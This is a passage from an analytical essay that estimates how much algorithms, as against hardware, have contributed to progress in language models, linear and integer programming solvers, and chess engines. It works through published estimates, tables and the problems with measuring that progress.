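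Fivefold annual growth in computation should add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. Adding the 0.297 from algorithms gives 0.57 units a year, close to the 0.55 observed. Algorithms then account for about 53% of the total.

However, the estimate of k comes from only three families of four models each:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic share if computation grows fivefold |
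|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 50% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 65% |

Including statistical error, the estimated gain ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that k is constant, which would be wrong if newer algorithms benefit more from extra computation, as experiments by Gundlach's team suggest.

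### Where the choice of benchmarks still matters

Joining benchmarks removes the ceiling of each one, but the resulting scale still depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions. A single number for capability also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on programming tasks and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Including more programming benchmarks would have raised the capability estimates for Claude models and changed which models counted as leading.

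Few models score well on a new benchmark at first, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues expect this to make the newest benchmarks look harder than they are.

Quick early gains on new benchmarks could also distort the joined scale. Old benchmarks are near their ceilings, so the measured position of the leading models depends mostly on recent benchmarks. If developers make quick gains whenever a new benchmark attracts their attention, the scale will capture each burst but miss the slower progress that follows. A steady trend on the scale could then overstate the long-run pace. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and the link with task length suggests that much of the progress is real.

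Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved faster on the scale after April 2024, by 0.69 units a year compared with 0.35 before. However, their method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later reported a 90% acceleration from the same month and linked it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, whose gains pretraining loss does not capture.

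### The cheapest model at each level

A simpler method is to choose a level of ability and track the least training computation that any model has needed to reach it. In December 2025, MIRI, the institute behind Grace's report, published a post called *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which did this for models released from 2023 to 2025. The post measured ability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model.

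| Index level | First model in the data | Record-setting models | Annual fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 10 | March 2023 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 15 | March 2023 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
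| 50 | August 2025 | 2 | 2-fold |
| 55 | August 2025 | 2 | 11-fold |
| 60 | August 2025 | 2 | 6-fold |

If easy savings come first, costs should fall fastest for the most recently reached levels. The table gives only weak support for this. The median fall is 13-fold a year for the levels that start in March 2023 and 26-fold for those that start between July 2024 and February 2025. Costs fell most slowly for the newest levels, but each of these has only two models, released less than two months apart. A better test would follow one level and see whether its cost fell more slowly over time, but lines with so few models are too short for that.

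The starting points are also unreliable. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, yet it starts the lines for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the data contain no weaker model from that time with a known training computation. GPT-3.5 had already passed level 5, and including it would probably make that line less steep. The line for level 45 starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but the drop came from a difference between the two developers, not from a tenfold algorithmic improvement during that week.

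The post offers two summaries of these lines, a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Leaving out level 45 reduces the average from 57-fold to 25-fold but hardly changes the median. One critic argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix. They got a median of about 10-fold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold, and didn't trust it either.

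Catch-up of this kind is also easier than progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, developers can use its output to train a smaller one, and they know the goal is reachable. Later models can use more computation for reasoning when they answer, which raises their scores without adding to their training computation. Developers have also had more time to prepare for the benchmarks. Hardly anyone was training models to use software tools in 2023, but tasks that require them count heavily in the index. After allowing for other evidence, the author estimated 20-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

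### Current estimates

Epoch AI's review found published intervals that together range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The table converts the main estimates into algorithmic shares, assuming training computation grows fivefold a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
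| Lowest published bound | 1.1 | 6% |
| Loss on fixed text | 2.7 | 38% |
| Joined benchmarks | 6 | 53% |
| Best guess in the 2026 review | 10 | 59% |
| Cheapest model at each level, median | 16 | 63% |
| Cheapest model at each level, weighted average | 60 | 72% |
| Highest published bound | 300 | 78% |

Some estimates agree more closely than these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long the computation requirement takes to halve: 8 months, based on pretraining loss; 6 months, based on an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive; and 7½ months, based on the falling price of running models. Because they measure different things, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

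The best guess of 10-fold a year also looks high for algorithms in the narrow sense. It implies that efficiency improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI's author suspects that better training data and gains that grow with computation explain much of the difference.

Anthropic's recent experience suggests that algorithms account for a large share of progress. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If "dominated" means a share above one half, and training computation grew fivefold a year, algorithms must have improved more than fivefold a year. That rate is compatible with the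 estimate from joined benchmarks but not with the central estimate from loss. If Anthropic's training runs grew more slowly, a smaller algorithmic gain would still make up more than half of the total.

Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training text and reinforcement learning. Estimates based on the final training run leave out much of this computation, so its benefits can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much computation to train. Counting only DistilBERT's own training gives a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT needed BERT, and training both took 3% more computation than training BERT alone.

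## What does the record of linear and integer programming solvers show?

Optimisation solvers have improved in bursts, some separated by a decade or more of little change. The share of progress attributed to algorithms therefore depends heavily on which years a study covers.

A linear program (LP) is a problem of choosing quantities to minimise a cost within given constraints, where the cost and constraints involve only sums of the quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. A mixed-integer program (MIP) also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers. Solvers usually start by ignoring this requirement and solving the LP that remains. If the answer is to buy 3.4 lorries, they split the problem in two, one with at most 3 lorries and one with at least 4, and repeat the process on each. This method, called branch and bound, may involve solving thousands of LPs for a single MIP, so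 faster LP methods also speed up MIP solving.

Commercial solvers provide an unusually clean record. CPLEX first appeared in 1988, and its developers kept the old versions, so they can run every version on the same machine and the same models. But the record follows one product, which can lag behind the field or catch up with it.

### A mature field that sped up

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes how progress in linear programming seemed to have ended before its fastest recorded period began. Bixby co-founded the company behind CPLEX and later worked for its rival Gurobi.

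The oldest practical method for solving an LP is George Dantzig's simplex algorithm of 1947. The allowed solutions form a many-sided shape, and the algorithm moves from corner to corner, improving the result as it goes. By the early 1970s, solvers had better rules for choosing the next corner and better ways of handling large models. The basic methods then stayed much the same until the mid-1980s. After nearly 40 years of work on the simplex algorithm, people generally believed that only faster machines would bring significant improvements.

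In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method that moves through the interior of the shape instead of following its edges. Researchers developed this idea into the barrier, or interior-point, methods that solvers use today. Competition from these methods also revived work on simplex. Developers turned the dual simplex algorithm, which works on a companion problem derived from the original, into a general-purpose method.

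*Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022) describes an airline model from the late 1980s with 4,420 constraints. The first version of CPLEX ran on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding even a feasible solution. A few years later, CPLEX 3.0 took 27,765 seconds on a workstation with the original simplex algorithm, 1,400 seconds with a barrier method and 273 seconds with dual simplex and a new rule for choosing steps. The best method was about 100 times faster than the original on the same machine.

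Bixby found a 3,300-fold algorithmic speedup across many models between 1988 and 2004, while machines became 1,600 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52% of the combined speedup.

This well-known series starts just as the stagnation ended. If algorithms had gained nothing between 1972 and 1988 while machines improved at their later rate, algorithms' share of the improvement from 1972 to 2004 would be 35%. The true share is probably higher because algorithms made some progress in those years, including software that simplifies a model before solving it.

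The series also starts with a young product. In a 1986 test, LINDO, an early solver for personal computers, was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe solver, but it ran on a machine about 15 times slower, so the software accounted for a factor of about 11. Bixby doesn't compare the first CPLEX with IBM's solver. If the first CPLEX was as far behind as LINDO, the field itself improved only 300-fold by 2004, and the algorithmic share falls to 44%.

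The choice of method has a smaller effect on the estimate. The 3,300-fold gain compares the original simplex algorithm in 1988 with whichever of three methods was fastest on each model in 2004. A user who doesn't know which to choose could alternate between all three on one processor, which takes at most three times as long as running the fastest alone. Dividing the gain by three lowers the algorithmic share only from 52% to 49%.

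### Slower progress after 2004

The burst of progress ended around 2004. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since then, and warned that LP could again become a bottleneck. In the 2022 account, Bixby says this pause ended in about 2015. Over the next seven years, simplex algorithms became roughly three times faster on large models.

Koch and colleagues cover both the pause and the recovery. The table compares their average speed-ups with Bixby's. Their log rates are calculated using twenty years as the length of their study period.

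| Problems | Period | Algorithmic gain | Hardware gain | Algorithmic log rate per year | Hardware log rate per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 1988 to 2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 52% |
| LP | 2001 to 2020 | 9 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 42% |
| MIP | 2001 to 2020 | 50 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 57% |

The algorithmic share for LP fell by only ten percentage points, although algorithms improved at less than a quarter of their earlier rate, because hardware progress also slowed, to about a third of its earlier rate. If machines had continued to improve at 0.46 a year, the later share would be 19%. A stable algorithmic share can therefore hide a sharp slowdown in algorithms.

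The period includes a decade of stagnation, so the ninefold gain probably came partly from the last years of the earlier burst and partly from the recovery after 2015. Koch and colleagues also compare the best of several solvers in each period. They say individual algorithms often didn't get faster; for many models, the best choice of solver and method improved.

Some of the ninefold gain also comes from hardware. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight processor cores, but their hardware factor of 20 is for a single core. If the extra cores contributed a factor of 2, for instance, the algorithmic gain would fall from 9 to 4.5, the hardware gain would rise from 20 to 40, and the algorithmic share would fall from 42% to 29%.

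### Integer programming and the jump of 1998

MIP methods stagnated for longer. According to Bixby, the commercial programs of the late 1990s still used largely the same MIP methods as those of the early 1970s. They became faster only because machines and LP algorithms did.

Meanwhile, theorists had produced three decades of useful ideas. One was the cutting plane, an extra constraint that rules out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. In the 1980s, two research teams added such ideas to commercial solvers and solved real problems that had seemed intractable, but the companies that sold the solvers still didn't adopt the ideas.

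Bixby measured the speed-up from each version of CPLEX to the next in a large experiment that began in late 2007. It used twelve versions, from 1.2 to 11, and 1,892 models from industry and research, collected over almost twenty years. Bixby recompiled every version for identical machines and gave it 30,000 seconds for each model, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, Bixby took the models that at least one of them could solve and calculated the geometric mean speed-up. An unsolved model counted as taking 30,000 seconds.

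Multiplying the eleven results gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000. The largest step, a factor of more than 10, came in 1998 with version 6.5, when the developers set out to add as many of the unused ideas as possible. The next largest, a factor of nearly 5.5, came when the dual simplex algorithm matured. The first step, from version 1.2 to 2.1, gave a factor of 3.1. On a log scale, these three steps account for half of the total. The other eight averaged a factor of about 1.9.

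The 1998 jump reflects when a company adopted the ideas, many of which had been published long before. A record based on research prototypes would have put much of this progress in the 1980s and made the 1970s and 1980s look less stagnant.

### One pair of solvers, two very different speed-ups

The figure of 29,000 comes from multiplying the speed-ups between successive versions. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11 on 1,734 models and found a geometric mean speed-up of only 67.9.

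An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree. Three versions of a solver each have 30,000 seconds per model. They solve model A in 100, 10 and 1 seconds. Only the third version solves model B, in 300 seconds. Comparing the first version directly with the third gives a speed-up of 100 for A. It also gives 100 for B if we use the time limit as the first version's time, so the average is 100. Comparing each version with the next gives a speed-up of 10 for the first step, based on A alone because neither version solves B. The second step gives 31.6, the geometric mean of 10 for A and 100 for B. Multiplying the two steps gives a total speed-up of 316.

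The direct comparison underestimates progress because the old solver would have needed more than 30,000 seconds for the models it failed to solve. On a set of 1,852 models, CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% within that limit, compared with 67% for CPLEX 11. The step-by-step method leaves out models that are too hard for both versions being compared, so it assumes that progress on them matched progress on the others. Checking this assumption would require running the old versions for far longer.

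Machines improved 1,600-fold over the sixteen years of Bixby's LP series. If they improved by the same factor between 1991 and 2007, the algorithmic share is 58% with the step-by-step figure and 36% with the direct one.

This disagreement makes it hard to tell whether MIP progress slowed after 1998. The table shows the main measurements, which use different models.

| Solvers compared | Period | Models | Speed-up | Log rate per year |
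|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11, step by step | 1991 to 2007 | 1,892 | 29,000 | 0.64 |
| CPLEX 1.2 and 11, directly | 1991 to 2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 0.26 |
| CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997 to 2002 | 758 | 12 | 0.50 |
| CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002 to 2012 | 2,928 | 4.7 | 0.16 |
| Gurobi 1.0 and 5.0 | 2009 to 2012 | – | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| Best solvers of each period | 2001 to 2020 | 105 | 50 | 0.20 |

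The CPLEX comparisons suggest that progress slowed after the rapid gains of the late 1990s, from 0.50 a year to 0.16. Gurobi's own measurements suggest the opposite. Its first version roughly matched CPLEX 11, so its later gains were not just a new product catching up. But a rate from three years of company tests is weak evidence about the field over a decade.

### Why averages look smooth

Bixby saw a significant improvement in almost every version of CPLEX, but progress on individual models is much less even. A model may go unsolved for years and then become easy to solve when a new technique suits it. Averaging over many models smooths out these jumps because they come at different times for different models.

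Suppose that a solver has ten releases, and each one makes a different 10% of 1,000 models 1,000 times faster to solve and leaves the rest unchanged. The geometric mean speed-up is 1,000^0.1, or about 2, at every release, even though no single model ever speeds up by a factor of 2.

Real gains vary almost as much. Koch and colleagues list nine MIPs that they solved twice, once with old software on an old computer and once with new software on a new one. Dividing the speed-ups by 20 to account for faster hardware gives algorithmic gains ranging from less than 2-fold to about 2,200-fold. In the most extreme case, the old solver examined 28,354 branches and the new one examined one.

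A sudden change shows up in the average only if it affects many models, as the 1998 release did. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea now helps a shrinking fraction of models. An idea that makes 5% of models ten times faster raises the geometric mean speed by only 12%. A smooth average may therefore come from a steady supply of narrow improvements, and it does not show when that supply will run out or when a broad improvement will arrive.

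Better MIP algorithms can also reduce the benefit of new hardware. Extra processor cores help mainly by examining several branches at once, but much of the algorithmic progress is in avoiding branches. Of the 339 MIPs that Koch and colleagues used, the old solvers finished two without branching, while the new ones finished 25, and extra cores do little for those 25.

### Linear programming on graphics chips

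Graphics processing units (GPUs) have recently changed linear programming. They perform many simple operations in parallel, but simplex and barrier methods depend on matrix factorisations, which are hard to parallelise this way. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs.

PDLP, a method developed at Google, avoids factorisations. It improves a trial solution over many steps that each take little computation, mostly multiplying the model's matrix by a list of numbers. In 2023 researchers adapted it to GPUs. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) reports that Gurobi, COPT, Xpress and other solvers now offer GPU versions of it.

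Lu and Tang compared several solvers on 49 public LPs from a collection that Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University maintains. These are some of their results without presolve, the step in which a solver simplifies the model first. The averages are geometric means, adjusted to reduce the influence of very short times.

| Method | Hardware | Average time (seconds) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
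| Gurobi's barrier method | 16 processor cores | 91 | 42 |
| PDLP | 16 processor cores | 334 | 40 |
| cuPDLPx, a successor of PDLP | one H100 GPU | 38 | 45 |
| H-PDLP, another successor | one H100 GPU | 39 | 45 |

The best GPU method is 2.4 times faster than Gurobi's barrier method, but it isn't clear how to divide the credit between the algorithm and the GPU. On ordinary processors, switching from the barrier method to PDLP makes the average time 3.7 times longer. If the change of algorithm is counted first, it is a slowdown, and the GPU accounts for more than the whole gain. If the GPU is counted first and does nothing for the barrier method, the new algorithm accounts for the whole gain. The Shapley value would average these two answers, but the average would mean little because neither change helps without the other.

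The newest example depends on the hardware in a similar way. In *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming*, Baicev, Park and colleagues (2026) run up to 16 variants of a method on the same problem and stop when one finishes. On smaller problems, a GPU can do this with little extra time because it reads the matrix from memory once for all the variants. On one set of mostly small quadratic programs, which are close relatives of LPs, this made the solver 5.5 times faster than a single variant. On Mittelmann's LPs, it was no faster than the best earlier GPU solvers.

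GPU algorithms have clearly improved, because new ones beat old ones on the same chip. In *On the Relationships Among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that their solver, HPR-LP, was 3.4 times faster than the 2023 GPU version of PDLP. That is a log rate of about 0.6 a year, slightly above the rate during the burst from 1988 to 2004.

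However, the 2023 program was slower than Gurobi's barrier method running on an ordinary processor. On Mittelmann's problems, the program took an average of 278 seconds, Gurobi took 119 and HPR-LP took 82. HPR-LP is therefore only 1.4 times as fast as Gurobi. A study that tracked only GPU solvers would count their catching up with Gurobi as progress for the whole field.

The solvers' relative speed also varies between problems far more than the average shows. HPR-LP solved one problem in 0.4 seconds, compared with Gurobi's 321, but took 3,950 seconds on another that Gurobi finished in 11. A user who can choose between the two methods for each problem gains more than either average suggests.

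Other comparisons show a smaller advantage for GPUs, or none. In Mittelmann's (2019) *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk updated in March 2026, the fastest solver on an ordinary processor, COPT, averaged 25 seconds on 65 LPs, and the fastest on an H100 GPU averaged 21. *D-PDLP* (2026) found COPT's simplex and barrier methods about twice as fast as cuPDLPx on a GPU. The difference between these results and those of Chen and colleagues is probably due in part to the choice of comparison solver and in part to presolve, which usually helps commercial solvers and which Chen and colleagues switched off.

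GPUs make a much larger difference to enormous problems. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) compares a new GPU solver with published times for ordinary processors. These are the four problems for which it gives a time for Gurobi:

| Problem | Gurobi | PDLP, ordinary processors | New solver, GPUs | Speed-up over Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Match | 32.4 hours | 9.3 hours | 373 seconds | 313 |
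| TSP-Gaia-10M | 28.1 hours | 3.0 hours | 335 seconds | 302 |
| Supply Chain | 2.5 hours | 18.9 hours | 224 seconds | 40 |
| Production Inventory | 5.8 hours | not solved | 2,358 seconds | 9 |

On the first two problems, PDLP was already several times faster than Gurobi on ordinary processors, so part of the gain is algorithmic whether the change of algorithm or of hardware is counted first. On the other two, PDLP was slower or failed. The mix of problems in a benchmark therefore affects both the size of the gain and how much of it seems to come from algorithms.

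GPU methods also produce less exact answers, and higher accuracy takes longer. In Lu and Tang's tests, H-PDLP took 11 seconds on average at low accuracy and 39 at high accuracy. To solve a MIP, branch and bound needs each LP solution to be at a corner of the allowed region, so that the next LP can start from it. Simplex provides such a solution directly, but other methods need an extra step that is hard to run in parallel. Solving LPs faster on GPUs may therefore do little to speed up MIPs.

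LP solvers have sped up again after their long pause, modestly on standard problems and greatly on some very large ones. The speedup required new algorithms, but most of it comes from hardware that the old algorithms couldn't use.

### The break in the public record

Independent evidence about the leading commercial solvers has become scarcer. For many years, Mittelmann ran them on public benchmarks, and their developers advertised the results. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi claimed to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. According to Mittelmann, Gurobi based these figures on 99 problems from a benchmark that was valid only when all 240 were used. Gurobi apologised, but IBM and FICO, the owners of CPLEX and Xpress, demanded that their solvers' results be removed.

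Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, though its results later returned. MindOpt, another commercial solver, withdrew on 24 December 2024. Gurobi argued that many of the test sets were too small, and that the organisers lacked the time and resources to check solutions thoroughly and detect excessive tuning, especially tuning with machine learning.

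Results from 2025 suggest that tuning is a problem. Mittelmann shuffled the rows and columns of the 240 MIPs, which doesn't change them mathematically. The solver OptVerse was 14% faster than COPT in the first test but 72% slower after a new shuffle. The software versions may also have changed, but a ranking that reverses so easily is a poor measure of progress.

The withdrawals also distort the trend. In 2023 Gurobi had the best public result, solving 227 of the 240 MIPs within two hours each. In late 2025, after Gurobi had withdrawn, the best result was 219. The machine and the order of the rows and columns had also changed, but Gurobi's absence alone could explain the drop. MIP solvers would appear to have got worse if progress were measured by the best public score.

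## What does the record of chess ratings show?

Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over several decades, and better algorithms probably account for at least half of the gain. But the best-known rating lists contain breaks, and the share due to algorithms depends on the strength of play at which researchers compare the programs. Among today's best programs, draws also hide much of the difference in strength.

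### How Elo ratings work

The Elo rating puts players on one scale according to their results against each other. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. This is the logistic curve again, in different units: every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The formula also works backwards. If the stronger player takes a fraction s of the points in a match, the rating difference is

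d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Chess has kept the same rules and scoring throughout the history of computing, and a program's opponents improve along with it, so the test doesn't become too easy and need replacing. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, chose chess for its long history and clear measure of performance, though commenters disputed whether it is a typical field. Each rating list sets its own starting point, so only differences in rating are meaningful, and 3,000 on one list need not equal 3,000 on another.

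Ratings give the same algorithmic share as the share formula if every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. If each doubling adds 60 points, for example, a program that gains 180 points on unchanged hardware has gained the equivalent of three doublings, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 8. If each doubling adds fewer points than the last, the two methods can disagree.

### Grace's estimate

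The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, has rated chess programs since 1984. The best rating on its list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. A 1994 estimate of the growth since 1960 was about 40 points a year. Grace concluded from these and other records that programs had improved by around 50 points a year over four decades, and that very noisy evidence was consistent with hardware providing about half of this improvement.

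Most of the noise comes from not knowing how many points faster hardware adds. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson had versions of the chess program Belle play each other, changing only how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra move added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. Searching one more move ahead takes roughly six times the speed, so 200 points per move is 77 points per doubling of speed. The rule of thumb on chess forums was 60 per doubling. Grace calculated only 0 to 30 from a change of hardware on the SSDF list.

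The table converts these figures into algorithmic shares, assuming that speed doubles every two years and programs gain 50 points a year in total.

| Basis | Points per doubling of speed | Points a year from hardware | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, below a rating of 2,000 | 77 | 39 | 23% |
| Forum rule of thumb | 60 | 30 | 40% |
| SSDF change, upper figure | 30 | 15 | 70% |
| SSDF change, lower figure | 0 | 0 | 100% |

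David Levy and Monty Newborn, two writers on computer chess, tried to support the figure of 200 points per level by showing that it matched the rise in the best programs' ratings between 1978 and 1989. Grace points out that this would mean software made almost no progress in those years, which is hard to believe.

### Breaks in the rating lists

On the SSDF list, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. SSDF had just moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. At the same time, Deep Rybka 3, a new version of the leading engine (the part of a chess program that chooses moves), overtook its predecessor. Attributing the whole jump to better software would credit algorithms with about 120 points that came from hardware.

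The rest of the jump was probably real. Two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also jumped when the new Rybka appeared, although neither had changed its hardware. The SSDF jump was roughly 120 points larger. Grace's comparison of all three lists is better evidence than Hippke's (2021) suggestion, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, that the jump was peculiar to the SSDF list. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the SSDF record from 1984 to 2018 and finds only one notable break, in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress.

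The other lists have problems too. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that some later jumps on that list most likely came from experiments with the rating method. On the CEGT list, all the top engines lost around 200 points at the start of 2012. The best software can't have got worse, because the programs of 2011 still existed.

Nearly all the algorithmic progress between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come in the Rybka jump. On equal hardware, the best engine of 2013 was 256 points above an early Rybka from 2006. If faster computers would have added 30 points a year, algorithms account for 55% of the total gain over the seven years, 74% over the first three years, which include the jump, and none over the last four.

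The flat period then ended. On the CCRL list, the engine Stockfish gained 379 points between version 3 in 2013 and version 13 in 2021, or about 47 a year. That is close to the old average, so a forecast based on the flat years would have been far too low.

### Christiano's two matches

Developers design an engine for the computers of their time, and some search methods are worth using only on fast computers. Christiano therefore divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

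To separate them, Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the new engine gets less and less computation until the two are equally strong. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets more and more computation until it catches up.

In Christiano's illustration, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware to equal the old engine's play on that hardware, so the algorithmic gain is 100-fold at the old level of play. The old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to equal the new engine's play on it, so the gain is 10,000-fold at the new level. If computers became 1,000 times faster in between, algorithms account for 40% of the progress on a log scale by the first comparison and 57% by the second.

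The first match measures progress on the task the old engine was built for, but understates that progress if people have stopped working on the task. The second also includes adaptation to larger machines. Christiano expected most published rates of software progress to fall between the rates from the two matches.

The proposal also excludes opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them took more computation than the old engine's developers had available. Endgame tables store the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. The largest take up 140 terabytes and add perhaps 50 points. Counting these tables as cleverer programming would exaggerate what human research achieved.

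### Hippke's experiments

Hippke (2020) had already run something close to the first match in *Measuring hardware overhang*. Stockfish 8, one of the best engines of 2016, played thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines. Hippke estimated that on a 1994 desktop computer it would reach 2,850 points, about the rating of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

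Hippke estimated that the advantage of modern algorithms was equivalent to at most about ten years of hardware progress, or a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in computation. The advantage was smaller on the much slower machines of the 386 era, because no algorithm could do very much with so little computation.

The 2021 follow-up replaced general measures of processor speed with the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second. This moved the estimated year when Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on available hardware from 1994 to 1997. The PC engines of the time reached that level in about 2006. The speeds assigned to each year could still be off by a factor of a few. The follow-up also shows how Stockfish 8's rating falls as its computation shrinks, and each row in the table has a quarter of the computation of the row above.

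| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

The same fourfold cut lowers the rating by 16 times as many points at the bottom of the range as at the top. A year of hardware progress therefore adds fewer points when computers are already faster, so hardware's share of progress, if calculated from ratings, will tend to shrink over time.

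The figures near the top are weak evidence on their own. The first halving of computation lowered the rating by 14 points in a match of 100 games, and the standard error would be about 15 points even if 80 of those games were draws. A similar experiment with the engine Houdini 3 also showed the flattening, so the flattening itself is not in doubt. But Houdini 3 kept gaining more than 70 points per doubling until about 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8. Developers test most changes in very short games, which may explain part of such differences.

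For the second match, Hippke's *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13. A good home processor became about 8 times faster between 2013 and 2021, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. The share formula gives an algorithmic share of 63%.

Hippke attributed 50 to 70% of the gain in rating points to better software. Eight times the computation gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points. That is half of the 379 points between the two versions on the CCRL list, but 30% of the 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests, where new versions play old ones. Testing versions against each other evidently inflates the difference. The CCRL figure also fits the match better. If three doublings are worth 189 points, the five doublings that Stockfish 3 needed are worth about 315. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less,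 so the result may not hold for slow chess.

### An engine from the 1990s on a modern computer

Going further back is harder because the old engine loses almost every game. In Hippke's first attempt, Stockfish beat Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, 1,000 times out of 1,000. Like a benchmark score of 100%, this result gives no finite estimate of the rating gap. In a longer run on rented computers, which Hippke reported under the same post, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and won none. That puts it 941 points behind, give or take 63.

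By this measure, Rebel was rated 2,415 on a Pentium computer from 1994 and 2,689 on the modern machine, so a roughly 200-fold increase in computation added only 274 points. Stockfish on the modern machine was rated 1,215 points higher than Rebel on the Pentium. Hippke therefore credited hardware with 23% of this gap and algorithms with 77%.

This calculation counts the hardware gain first, with Rebel as the engine. Hippke's results for Stockfish 8 allow a rough calculation in the other order. Rebel examined about 90,000 positions per move on the Pentium, and Stockfish 8 would have a rating of about 2,870 if it examined the same number. The better algorithm would then add 455 points on the old machine, or 37% of the gap, and hardware would add the rest. The algorithm's average share across the two orders, its Shapley value, is 57%.

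Both calculations assume that every engine needs the same amount of compute per position, and both combine ratings from two lists. If the lists' scales differ by 100 points, Hippke's 77% could be anywhere from 72% to 84%, but the order of counting makes a much larger difference.

### How draws compress ratings

Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and the best engines now draw most games that start from a level position. An engine that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest scores 55%, which the rating formula converts to a lead of only 35 points. If 98% of games are draws, even an engine that never loses can lead by at most 7 points.

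This had begun to affect Stockfish's tests by 2017. In *Stockfish Dev vs Stockfish 8 (1 Year anniversary)*, gogamoga reported a 1,000-game match between the latest version and a year-old release. The latest version won 166 games, lost 66 and drew 768. It won two and a half times as often as it lost, but its lead was only 36 rating points. With the same ratio of wins to losses and half as many draws, its lead would have been about 95 points.

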